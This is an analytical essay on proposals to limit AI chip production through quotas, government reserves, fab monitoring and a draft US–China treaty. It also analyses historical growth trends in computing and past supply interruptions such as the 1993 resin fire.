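The non-proliferation treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, and they limited their own arsenals only after decades of building them. Scher and colleagues note that under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads. START is a more relevant precedent than the non-proliferation treaty for limiting the leading chip producers, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to act early because it came so late.

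### Would China agree?

Branwen thought China was very unlikely to join a Western plan to slow chipmaking. Its government depends on economic growth for its authority, and a large domestic chip industry would have the money and connections to fight restrictions. Chinese leaders tend to see international agreements as tools of a system that works against them. They also claim the right to do whatever Western countries did while developing, an argument they have made about carbon emissions. Branwen also speculated that people in China might feel less anxious about intelligent machines, but he based this mainly on remarks about Japan, so it deserves little weight.

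He expected many of these attitudes to change before 2040. Every leading-edge fab was then in a country allied with the United States, but that could also change over time and weaken the proposal. An architect of the Chinese processor Loongson predicted that it would match Intel's processors by about 2031. US export controls have since given China another reason to distrust Western limits and build its own fabs. A plan that depends on China's consent therefore has to offer China a share of control.

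### A yearly quota or a government reserve

More recent proposals focus on AI chips and on how much computing capacity factories produce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) examines two ways to limit that capacity. Its nineteen authors, who come from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, do not all favour the measures it describes.

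People who favor regulating compute argue that governments can control it more easily than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips use a lot of power and are hard to hide, owners can deny other people access, officials can measure computing capacity, and only a few companies supply the chips.

The simpler option is a quota, a legal limit on how much AI computing capacity companies may produce each year. It would slow the growth of compute and might give safety research time to catch up. But a quota would probably raise prices and discourage companies from building factories. If governments later wanted more chips, lifting the quota might have little effect for several years, because the extra factories would not exist. A quota also gives a government no say over who receives the chips, though higher prices would shut out poorer buyers.

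Sastry and colleagues doubt that higher prices would win chipmakers over to a quota. The industry is so concentrated that its leading companies can already set high prices, and a further cut in output would probably reduce their profits. That would give them a lasting reason to campaign against the quota, though a mild quota might still suit them.

The alternative is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out their capacity at a chosen pace. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve's managers could review the evidence every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing a little too quickly, they might deliver half of each order and hold the other half for at least six months. Chipmakers would still sell everything they produced, so they would keep building fabs, and governments could speed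 up the supply again without waiting years for new plants.

The paper compares the chip reserve to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and to central banks, but chips lose value faster than oil or money. Between 2016 and 2022, computation per dollar on Nvidia's flagship chips rose about 1.6-fold a year. If the value of a stored chip fell at that rate, it would lose about 21% in six months and 38% in a year. The reserve could earn some of this back by letting people use the chips for graphics or low-risk AI projects. Starting it would still probably cost more than the roughly $53 billion that four large designers spent on producing their chips in 2025.

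A quota costs the government less, while a reserve is easier to reverse and gives officials much more control.

### Monitoring the fabs or closing them

Either plan needs a way to check what factories are doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists five measures for chip manufacturing and grades how ready each is. A "high" grade means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant work, and "low" that nobody has a working prototype. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than humans.

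| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Restrict manufacturing equipment and materials | Medium |
| Observe and inspect working fabs | Medium |
| Shut down fabs in a way other countries can verify | High |
| Check that new chips contain approved built-in controls | Low |

These grades are the authors' preliminary judgments and cover only the technology. Officials could confirm a shutdown with satellite images and electricity records, but governments may not be ready to order one.

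Barnett and colleagues also outline a Chip Production Moratorium, a worldwide pause in the production of new AI computing hardware that would cover a few dozen advanced fabs. They argue that rival states could easily verify it for themselves, because they would only have to confirm that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips, not inspect the programs running in data centres. They suggest that one state might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, but they do not explain how.

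A complete shutdown of a fab is easy to verify. Limits on a fab that stays open are harder to verify, because many advanced fabs can make phone processors as well as AI chips. A satellite image cannot show which of them a working fab is producing, or whether it has made a million AI chips or 1.2 million. To enforce a limit on AI chips, governments would have to either close the whole fab and lose its other products, or send inspectors inside. A moderate quota therefore requires much more trust and access than a complete shutdown.

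Barnett and colleagues say the plan's success depends on how soon governments adopt it. They cite forecasts that AI compute will grow tenfold within two years, or about 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI measured slower growth of 2.6 times over one year. Even at that rate, waiting a year to impose the moratorium would freeze the stock of compute at 2.6 times its current level.

The paper claims that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or on research on AI algorithms. It is short and offers no calculation to support this. Developers could still train for longer or gather more of the existing chips into one project, so the claim needs much stronger evidence.

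### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have written a full draft treaty whose main aim is to ban large AI training runs. Production controls would support the ban by ensuring that every new AI chip goes where inspectors can monitor it. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to agree on every major decision, and a technical body would run the inspections.

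Under Article VI of the draft, which covers chip production, inspectors would follow AI chips from the fab to an approved data centre. They would monitor the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and processors, then the testing, packaging and assembly of the finished chips. They would also track important inputs such as EUV lithography machines. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

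Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to identify AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that AI models use constantly. This seems workable for now, but designers could change their chips to avoid the definition. The draft leaves the exact wording to a later annex. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors monitor former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, the vehicles that left. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to inspect, because nobody can judge a chip's function from the outside.

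The draft sets no limit on total chip output, but the council "may impose" a ceiling on annual production, high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth for approved uses. This would nearly freeze the installed stock. The ceiling is meant to prevent "breakout", where a country leaves the treaty and quickly builds a dangerous AI with chips it has accumulated. Because the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could block the ceiling.

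If monitoring proved impossible, the authors would consider banning all production of new AI chips. They prefer to keep production going because existing AI systems are useful. A ban would still require inspections to check that the factories had closed or switched to other products.

The draft treats manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips:

| Item | Sale to a treaty member | Sale to a non-member |
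|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the council's consensus | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation and tracking |

An AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips that each last four years. If it receives no more, it will have none left after the fourth year. If it instead buys equipment that makes 100,000 of these chips a year, it will have 400,000 in service by then and can keep replacing them. Scher and colleagues particularly worry that a country might join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

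The draft also restricts research into new ways of making AI chips and more efficient chip designs. A new manufacturing method might let someone produce chips outside the monitored factories, and a data centre with more efficient chips would use less power and be easier to hide. These restrictions address Kurzweil's expectation that a new technology will take over when an old one is blocked. The draft restricts research on AI algorithms too, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they already have.

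Policing chip research would be a huge task. The main hardware companies employ about 900,000 people, although only a small share of them do critical research. One proposal is to monitor companies instead of individuals, on the grounds that a few people could not build a fab by themselves. That is reasonable for manufacturing but less convincing for theoretical work that a small group could do without a factory.

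Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because it makes most AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it allows international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What a limit would cost

A broad limit on chips would hurt ordinary users. Branwen warned that it would keep processing power expensive, which would most affect cheap devices and poorer countries. He also accepted that slower economic growth kills people, because poverty does. A limit on AI chips alone would affect fewer people. Scher and colleagues expect it to do little harm to other products, since AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone processors. But under their draft, countries that refuse to join would face controls on buying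 any chip made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including many unrelated to AI.

Some individuals would lose out as well. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes a limit of perhaps eight unmonitored H100 chips per person. The page with the proposal, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, acknowledges that this would hold back some interesting projects. But it notes that nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000, so few private owners would notice the limit.

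The regulator's power is a more serious concern. An authority that bought nearly all new AI chips could ruin a company by refusing to supply it, or favour one with political connections. Sastry and colleagues note that societies rarely trust officials to set the pace of an entire technical field, and they leave open whether doing so would be wise. They recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, reviewing controls regularly and giving people legal protection against misuse. These safeguards would help with a quota or a reserve, but the regulator would still have the power to decide how much computing the world gets.

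Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI hardware and tracks researchers. They answer that superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. This may persuade readers who share their fears. But readers who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that a few people could control it, would have to accept a definite expansion of state power to prevent a concentration of power they consider speculative.

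Every government would also have an incentive to cheat, and a secret supply of chips would be worth more the better the limit worked. The draft treaty is meant to make membership more attractive than cheating. Members could keep making, buying and using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to chips and equipment and might face sanctions.

Enforcement is much weaker against the United States and China, the two most important members. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. But each of these inspections needs the council's consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on the two countries' intelligence agencies to detect large violations independently. They might detect a new fab, but they would be less likely to detect a modest amount of extra production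 at an existing one.

No country had accepted a world limit on chip production when Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. They wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore proposed starting with openness and trust-building measures and adding stricter controls in stages. This is more realistic than asking for the whole treaty at once. But the number of installed chips would keep growing during the early stages, and by their own argument it would become harder to find and monitor them all.

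## How well an exponential curve fits the record

Computing hardware has grown enormously, but much less smoothly than it appears to in the usual charts. Two measures of the same AI chips over the same twelve months can differ by a factor of nearly two. Kurzweil and people who want to limit chip production both rely on growth rates. His argument depends on growth so steady that wars and recessions had no lasting effect on it, while they cite fast growth as a reason to act quickly.

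### How a straight line can mislead

Steady growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the chart can hide large interruptions because each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Suppose computing speed per dollar doubles every three years, Kurzweil's figure for 1910 to 1950, and then stops improving for five years. When growth resumes, speed per dollar is 3.2 times lower than it would have been without the pause, a difference of half a power of ten. On a chart twelve centimetres tall that covers twelve powers of ten, this lowers the line by five millimetres. If individual machines already lie up to a centimetre above or below the line, readers are unlikely to notice the drop.

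A regression returns a growth rate for any series that rises, even one that stayed flat for a year, jumped and then grew slowly. Fitting a line by computer therefore doesn't show that the growth was exponential.

Growth that is about to run out is even harder to spot. The standard S-curve is the logistic:

*N* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate, and *t*₀ is the moment when *N* reaches half the ceiling. *N* grows at the rate *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), so an industry still grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of its ceiling, and at 90% when it is at 10%.

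Growth toward a ceiling can look exponential in its early years. In a hypothetical industry, output initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. In the three years it takes to climb from 0.7% to 10% of its ceiling, output multiplies by 2.47, 2.44 and 2.35. Real sales estimates are too imprecise to show such small differences, so anyone measuring the industry over those years would report exponential growth. Over the next four years, the factors fall to 2.17, 1.89, 1.55 and 1.28, and output reaches 81% of its ceiling. The slowdown would be clear from all seven years of data.

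Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over each time growth in the current one is about to slow, and a series of S-curves can look like a single exponential over a long period. But the chart only shows that successors arrived in the past, not how close the present technology is to its limit.

### A century of computing per dollar

The economist William Nordhaus covered much of the same history as Kurzweil in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He compared the cost of calculating by hand, by mechanical calculator and by computer. He found that performance had improved over calculation by hand by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, which supports Kurzweil on the size of the change.

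Nordhaus, however, found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In an earlier version of his paper, from 2001, he estimated perhaps a tenfold improvement over the whole century before the war, followed by average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

The two accounts differ greatly for the first half of the twentieth century. Kurzweil estimates that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, a gain of about 10,000 times. Nordhaus's figures imply a gain of at most about 800 times, made up of a tenfold gain by 1940, assuming the entire prewar gain came after 1910, and a further 80-fold gain by 1950. Kurzweil describes a curve that bends gently upwards all century, while Nordhaus's figures look more like a nearly flat line followed by a steep one, with the change coming when engineers replaced wheels and relays with electronics.

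Later data don't show Kurzweil's acceleration continuing either. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Today's AI chips developed from this kind of chip. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, which is about a 64-fold gain over the fifteen years. Doubling every year, the pace Kurzweil reported in 2001, would have produced a gain of more than 32,000-fold.

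The pace has picked up again more recently. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, a market commentary by Heffernan, cites an August 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that the speed per dollar of AI chips has risen by roughly 49% a year since 2023.

| Period | Doubling time of computing speed per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Century before the Second World War | about 30 years | Nordhaus |
| 1910–1950 | 3 years | Kurzweil |
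| 1950–1966 | 2 years | Kurzweil |
| 1940–2001 | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| Around 2001 | 1 year | Kurzweil |
| 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu |
| Since 2023 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI, cited by Heffernan |

These researchers measured different machines doing different work, so small differences between their growth rates mean little. The choice of sample alone can change a rate a lot. Heffernan reports that 16-bit speed has doubled every 2.3 years across AI chips in general, but every 1.43 years in a study of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Still, it's hard to find steady acceleration in the table. If the growth rate had kept rising as Kurzweil expected, the doubling time would now be well under a year.

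Kurzweil's own count for the postwar period also implies a slower rate than his headline one. He counts slightly more than 32 doublings of performance between the first programmable computers, built during the Second World War, and 2001, or about one every 1.8 years. This count measures performance rather than performance per dollar, but the rate is closer to Nordhaus's average than to a doubling every year.

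### How many machines cover the Depression and the wars?

The claim that computing grew straight through the Great Depression and two world wars depends on very few machines. Only five of the 49 machines Kurzweil listed in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* date from before 1939.

The list has no machines from the First World War, going from a Monroe calculator of 1911 to an IBM tabulator of 1919. It has none from the Depression either, since the next machine after the National Ellis 3000 of 1928 is Konrad Zuse's Z2 of 1939. The list therefore can't show whether computing improved steadily through the 1930s or stagnated for most of the decade and caught up at the end.

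The record includes four machines from the Second World War: the Z2, Bell Laboratories' Model 1, Zuse's Z3 and Colossus, which British codebreakers used. These are better evidence that progress continued, but Colossus existed because a government at war wanted it and paid for it. The war increased the money and talent going into computing, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if governments tried to reduce both.

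Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who studies technological change, argued in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003) that the history of chips and computers did not support Kurzweil's broader law, because improvement had come at different rates in different periods and on different measures. In a reply that year, Kurzweil said that Tuomi was mainly disputing the rate. He considered growth still exponential if the doubling time was three years in one period and eighteen months in another, and he saw the changes of pace as minor compared with the overall rise.

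Kurzweil is right that uneven exponential growth can still improve a technology enormously. But his reply concedes that the growth isn't steady, and steadiness is what makes the trend look like a law. If the doubling time can vary between one year and three, something must determine it, and a government may be able to influence that.

### AI chips since 2022

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for AI hardware that are easy to confuse.

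| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6 times | 5 months |
| The same | since 2024 | about 2.5 times | 9 months |
| The same, January 2026 estimate | since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Installed stock, peak 8-bit speed | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Installed capacity for agentic inference | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5 months |
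| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | about 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | about 5 times | 5 months |

The first three rows measure the same quantity. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as the growth of total capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. In October, it estimated growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The January estimate is higher mainly because it starts earlier and includes the boom of 2023, so the difference is not evidence of a sudden slowdown during 2026.

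Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia show how much depends on where one starts:

| Quarter | Nvidia sales in H100-equivalents | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 71,000 | |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | |
| Q2 2023 | 212,000 | 3.0 times |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8 times |
| Q2 2024 | 682,000 | 3.2 times |
| Q4 2024 | 1,238,000 | 2.8 times |
| Q2 2025 | 1,897,000 | 2.8 times |

Comparing only second quarters gives growth of 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 times, which is close to a perfect exponential, but comparing only fourth quarters shows growth falling by half. Nvidia's sales of computing capacity barely rose during the last three quarters of 2022, shot up in 2023 as the H100 arrived and ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, and have grown more evenly since.

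These figures are estimates, because companies rarely say how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides revenue by estimated prices for Nvidia and AMD, and starts from the size of Amazon's data centres for Amazon. The uncertainty is largest for China. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Growth rates are more reliable than levels, because an error that halves every year's figure leaves the growth rate unchanged, though an error that grows or shrinks over time distorts it.

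Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. It could reflect a shortage of components or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

Growth in the installed stock lags growth in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew by a factor of 2.7. In the year to mid-2026, the stock grew by a factor of 2.6. Because most of the stock was bought recently, its growth rate gradually approaches that of sales, and it should settle near a factor of 2.5 a year if sales keep growing at their present pace.

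The number of chips has grown far more slowly than their computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 2.25 million chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later, a rise of 20%, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.9. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than the year before, but each of its newer Blackwell chips combines two large pieces of silicon, so the chip count understates how much silicon it used.

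This makes some popular forecasts doubtful. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world has about 20 million AI chips, and that the number should double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Nine months is Epoch AI's doubling time for new computing capacity. Applying it to the number of chips gives far too high a total, unless manufacturers start making chips much faster than they did in 2025.

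### Data centres, training runs and agents

The largest data centre had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI puts the doubling time at seven months. The trend reflects concentration as well as growth, because an owner can set a record by putting more of the world's chips in one place.

The record also moves in steps. Epoch AI's timeline has Colossus 2, in Tennessee, reaching 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and the next larger site opening in October 2027 with about 2 million. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, likewise expects no site to pass Colossus 2 by much for some time. If the record doubled every seven months, it would more than quadruple in those 15 months. But two sites planned for the three months after October 2027 would raise the record to 3.7 million. Because the record depends on when a few sites open, a person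 checking the trend in the summer of 2027 might conclude that growth had stopped, and one checking six months later might think it had resumed at full speed.

Training compute has grown fastest over the longer period. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. For leading models since 2018, an Epoch AI breakdown that Heffernan cites attributes yearly growth factors of 1.7 to more chips, 1.5 to longer training and 1.4 to faster chips. The product of these factors is about 3.6, which is lower than five because the breakdown covers different models and years.

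Training compute can't outgrow the hardware forever. If the largest run grows fivefold each year while the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% within seven years. Training compute therefore has a ceiling that rises with the hardware, and it might already be approaching the bend of an S-curve, where growth slows, without the data showing it. In a summary Epoch AI updated in 2026, the largest run it knew of was still Grok 4, released in 2025. This could mean that growth has slowed, or only that companies now disclose less.

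In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported the newest measure, capacity for agentic inference, which means running trained AI models as agents that carry out long tasks. This capacity grew 4.6-fold, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover all the AI chips sold so far, so extra chips don't explain the difference.

The difference comes from the way Epoch AI calculates how many requests a chip can handle at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the test case as a model that already holds 262,000 tokens (pieces of words) of earlier text in memory and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. This work depends heavily on the size and speed of a chip's memory and on the links between chips. Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of it as the older H200, though its advantage in peak speed is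 much smaller. As a result, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's capacity for this work but only 50% of its peak computing speed.

The index describes potential capacity. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 with a real model, Kimi K3, it got about half the calculated throughput. Much of the 4.6-fold rise also came from a single change of chip generation. Moving from the GB300 to its successor, Nvidia's VR200, should bring only a 2.2-fold increase, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

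The gap between 2.6 and 4.6 is a practical problem for a government that wanted to limit AI, because a cap on peak operations per second would have missed much of the increase in useful work that year.

### How much of the growth comes from spending

The computing capacity people buy equals the money they spend multiplied by the capacity each dollar buys. Any growth in capacity therefore splits into two factors:

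growth in capacity = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

In Epoch AI's sales data, most of the growth in the computing capacity Nvidia sold came from higher spending rather than better price-performance. Nvidia sold 71,000 H100-equivalents for about $2.7 billion in the second quarter of 2022, and 1.9 million for about $32.9 billion three years later. Capacity grew by a factor of 26.6, spending by 12.1 and price-performance by 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, spending accounts for 76% of the growth (ln 12.1 / ln 26.6) and price-performance for 24%.

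The same calculation works for other periods and measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) covers more than 500 large clusters of AI chips from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year, while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. For the most recent years, one can combine Epoch AI's 2.5-fold growth in new capacity with its estimate that performance per dollar rises 49% a year, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same period.

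| What grew | Capacity | Spending | Price-performance | Spending's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly sales, Q2 2022 to Q2 2025 | 26.6 times | 12.1 times | 2.2 times | 76% |
| Five makers' quarterly sales, Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 54% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.25 times | 76% |
| New capacity, per year, since about 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.49 times | 56% |

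Spending accounts for more than half of the growth in every row. Its share was lower in 2024–2025 because buyers were switching to Blackwell, and such a switch happens only every couple of years. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 cost $25,000, while the same peak 8-bit speed cost about $14,600 with the B200, an early Blackwell chip. With the next chip in the series, the B300, it cost more, about $17,000, though the B300 would compare better on a measure that counted its extra memory.

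The split between spending and price-performance is rough because Epoch AI's data use one fixed price for each type of chip, which leaves out any discount or shortage premium. The assumed H100 price of $25,000 is also well below the $34,000 in Epoch AI's own comparison of flagship chips. If real H100 prices were higher early on and fell later, price-performance would account for more of Nvidia's growth. But average prices per unit of computing would have had to fall more than twice as far as they do in the data to bring spending's share of that growth down from 76% to half.

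Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to keep increasing their spending, but lenders will want to see profits. AI developers' spending has risen even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count.

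Larger projects also take longer. AI companies could once rent the modest number of chips they needed. Epoch AI argues that they now have to finance new data centres and more chip factories, and that they will want to see results from one expansion before paying for the next. That wait should slow growth even if the money is available.

Spending could stop rising without any government restrictions. If it did, and price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, new capacity would grow about fivefold over four years, compared with 39-fold at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

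### More research for each doubling

Gains in price-performance also depend on rising research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated this effort by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as it had in the early 1970s.

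Moore's law looks constant over that period, with density growing by about 35% a year. According to Bloom and colleagues, an 18-fold rise in research effort offset a fall of about 6.8% a year in the progress each researcher produced.

Some of that research went into goals other than density, such as lower power use, so the fall in productivity may be somewhat overstated. But a fall is consistent with Moore's own warning about capital costs, and only a very large error could explain away an 18-fold increase.

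A simple model shows what would happen if the effort stopped rising. Let *A* be the density of a chip and *S* the research effort. Suppose that progress gets harder as chips get denser:

growth rate of *A* = *αS* / *A*^*β*

The constant *α* sets the scale, and *β* measures how quickly the work gets harder. Dividing the 6.8% annual fall in productivity by the 35% annual growth in density gives a *β* of about 0.2. While *S* grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, density grows exponentially. If *S* stays constant from today, the equation gives

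*A* = *A*₀(1 + 0.07*t*)⁵

where *t* is in years and *A*₀ is today's density. This still grows without limit, but it is no longer exponential. After ten years, density would be 14 times its starting level, compared with 32 times if it kept doubling every two years. After twenty years it would be 80 times, compared with 1,024.

Kurzweil's basic model assumes that each increase in knowledge makes the next one proportionally easier. Bloom and colleagues' data suggest that advances in chips have instead become harder to achieve over half a century. Better tools helped, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved, and companies made up the difference by hiring more people.

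The inputs rose because better chips earned more money, which paid for more research and larger orders. This cycle has continued for fifty years, and it explains why companies would resist a limit. It doesn't make the growth unstoppable, though, because the cycle depends on companies being free to expand, and a limit would take away that freedom.

The effect of a restriction depends on which input it limits. Money pays for wafers, memory, packaging and factories, so a firm ceiling on those would turn most additional spending into higher prices. Designers could still get more computing out of each wafer, so part of the growth in price-performance would continue. A ceiling on the number of chips would have been much weaker than one on wafers in the year to the third quarter of 2025, when computing capacity nearly tripled with only 20% more chips.

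The effect on research is less predictable. Companies that can't expand may cut research because they have less to gain from a new generation of factories. But if a ceiling limits the number of chips or wafers, companies can sell more computing only by improving their designs, so they might spend more on research than before. A ceiling on computing capacity would remove most of that incentive, but inspectors would have to agree on how to measure capacity.

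## What past interruptions and production limits did

Nobody has put a legal ceiling on the world's chip output, so the nearest evidence comes from times when output fell for other reasons. Fires, power failures and a flood have cut supplies of memory chips and disk drives, and in 1987 the Japanese government told its chipmakers to produce less. Each case is a natural experiment, because one can extend the earlier price trend and compare it with the actual price.

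### Telling a delay from a slowdown

If a product's price normally falls at a steady rate, it follows

*p* = *p*₀ e^(−*rt*)

where *p*₀ is the starting price, *r* the rate of decline and *t* the time in years. Suppose that after an interruption the actual price is *R* times the price on this line. The product is then ln *R* / *r* years behind schedule. If the price normally halves every year, *r* is 0.69, and a price at twice the trend means a delay of one year. If it normally halves every three years, the same gap means a delay of three years.

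*R* returns to one after a temporary spike, settles at a higher value after a level shift, and keeps rising after a slope change. A price can return to its old level without returning to its trend. If a price that normally halves every year takes two years to get back to its old level, it is still four times its trend value.

The estimated effect of an interruption depends heavily on which earlier trend one extends. In Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the speed of Intel's desktop processors on one set of standard test programs rose by about 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 but by only 33% a year over the next four years. Extending the first rate to 2004 would have predicted a 6.2-fold gain, twice the actual gain of 3.1-fold. Someone who didn't know the history might have mistaken this slowdown for the effect of a disaster in 2000.

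People also tend to remember the accidents that moved prices, so a list of famous shortages makes the industry look more fragile than it is. Such a list leaves out events like the August 2025 fire that stopped production at a Japanese plant, which supplies Samsung and the memory maker Kioxia with a gas for cleaning chipmaking equipment. Claims Journal's *Japan Gas Plant Fire Spurs Fears of Chip Supply Chain Disruption* (2025) reported that Kioxia expected no immediate effect on its output.

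### The resin fire of 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made an epoxy resin for the plastic housing around chips.

Estimates of the plant's share of world supply vary. The Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) put it at more than half, and Tech Monitor put it at 60%. The memory-chip analyst Jim Handy gives over 90% in *Fire at SK hynix Plant in Wuxi, China*, but he was writing twenty years later and puts the fire in the wrong year, so the lower figures are probably more accurate.

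Distributors raised the price of a one-megabyte memory module from $33 to between $65 and $72 in about a week, according to Tech Monitor. But nobody had run out of resin. Most chipmakers had one or two months' supply in stock, and other resin makers had spare capacity. By Handy's account, the industry found plenty of substitutes within a week.

Buyers had doubled the price by rushing to protect themselves. Large computer makers suffered less because they had long-term contracts. According to a press report quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, they paid an average of $55 for memory that had cost them $37 in May. Small firms and people upgrading their own machines had to pay the spot price, the price for immediate delivery. Sumitomo had the plant running again after about four months. The Los Angeles Times article *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* reported that the US industry's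 trade association then declared the danger of a shortage over.

Branwen suspects that the fire had a longer effect, because a chart of memory prices shows a plateau from about 1993 to 1997. Handy agrees that there was a shortage until the end of 1995, but says it was already developing before the fire and continued for other reasons. Handy's explanation is more convincing, since a resin shortage could hardly have lasted two years when substitutes were available within a week.

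Dates alone can't show that the fire caused the plateau, because the same reasoning would credit the fire with the faster progress that followed. Flamm finds that from the mid-1990s chipmakers introduced new manufacturing processes every two years instead of every three, and the cost of a transistor fell faster. He credits a road map that coordinated the industry's suppliers. The fire did cause a price spike, and perhaps turned a mild shortage into a severe one.

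In 2013, a fire hit an SK Hynix factory in China that made almost one sixth of the world's computer memory (Wang, 2013, *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*). Handy recalled the earlier case, expected the same pattern, and advised his clients to settle long-term supply contracts as soon as possible. That was sensible for each client, but if every buyer follows such advice, the rush for contracts can drive up prices.

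### Two power failures in Japan

On 8 December 2010 the voltage dropped for about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba plant making flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards. The plant took two days to return to full operation. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that the interruption reduced the plant's flash memory output for the quarter by 20% and the world's by 7.5%.

Two idle days are only about 2% of a quarter, so most of the loss must have come from wafers that were partway through production when the power dipped. Because a wafer spends weeks in the fab, the fab always holds a large stock of unfinished chips, and an interruption can ruin many of them.

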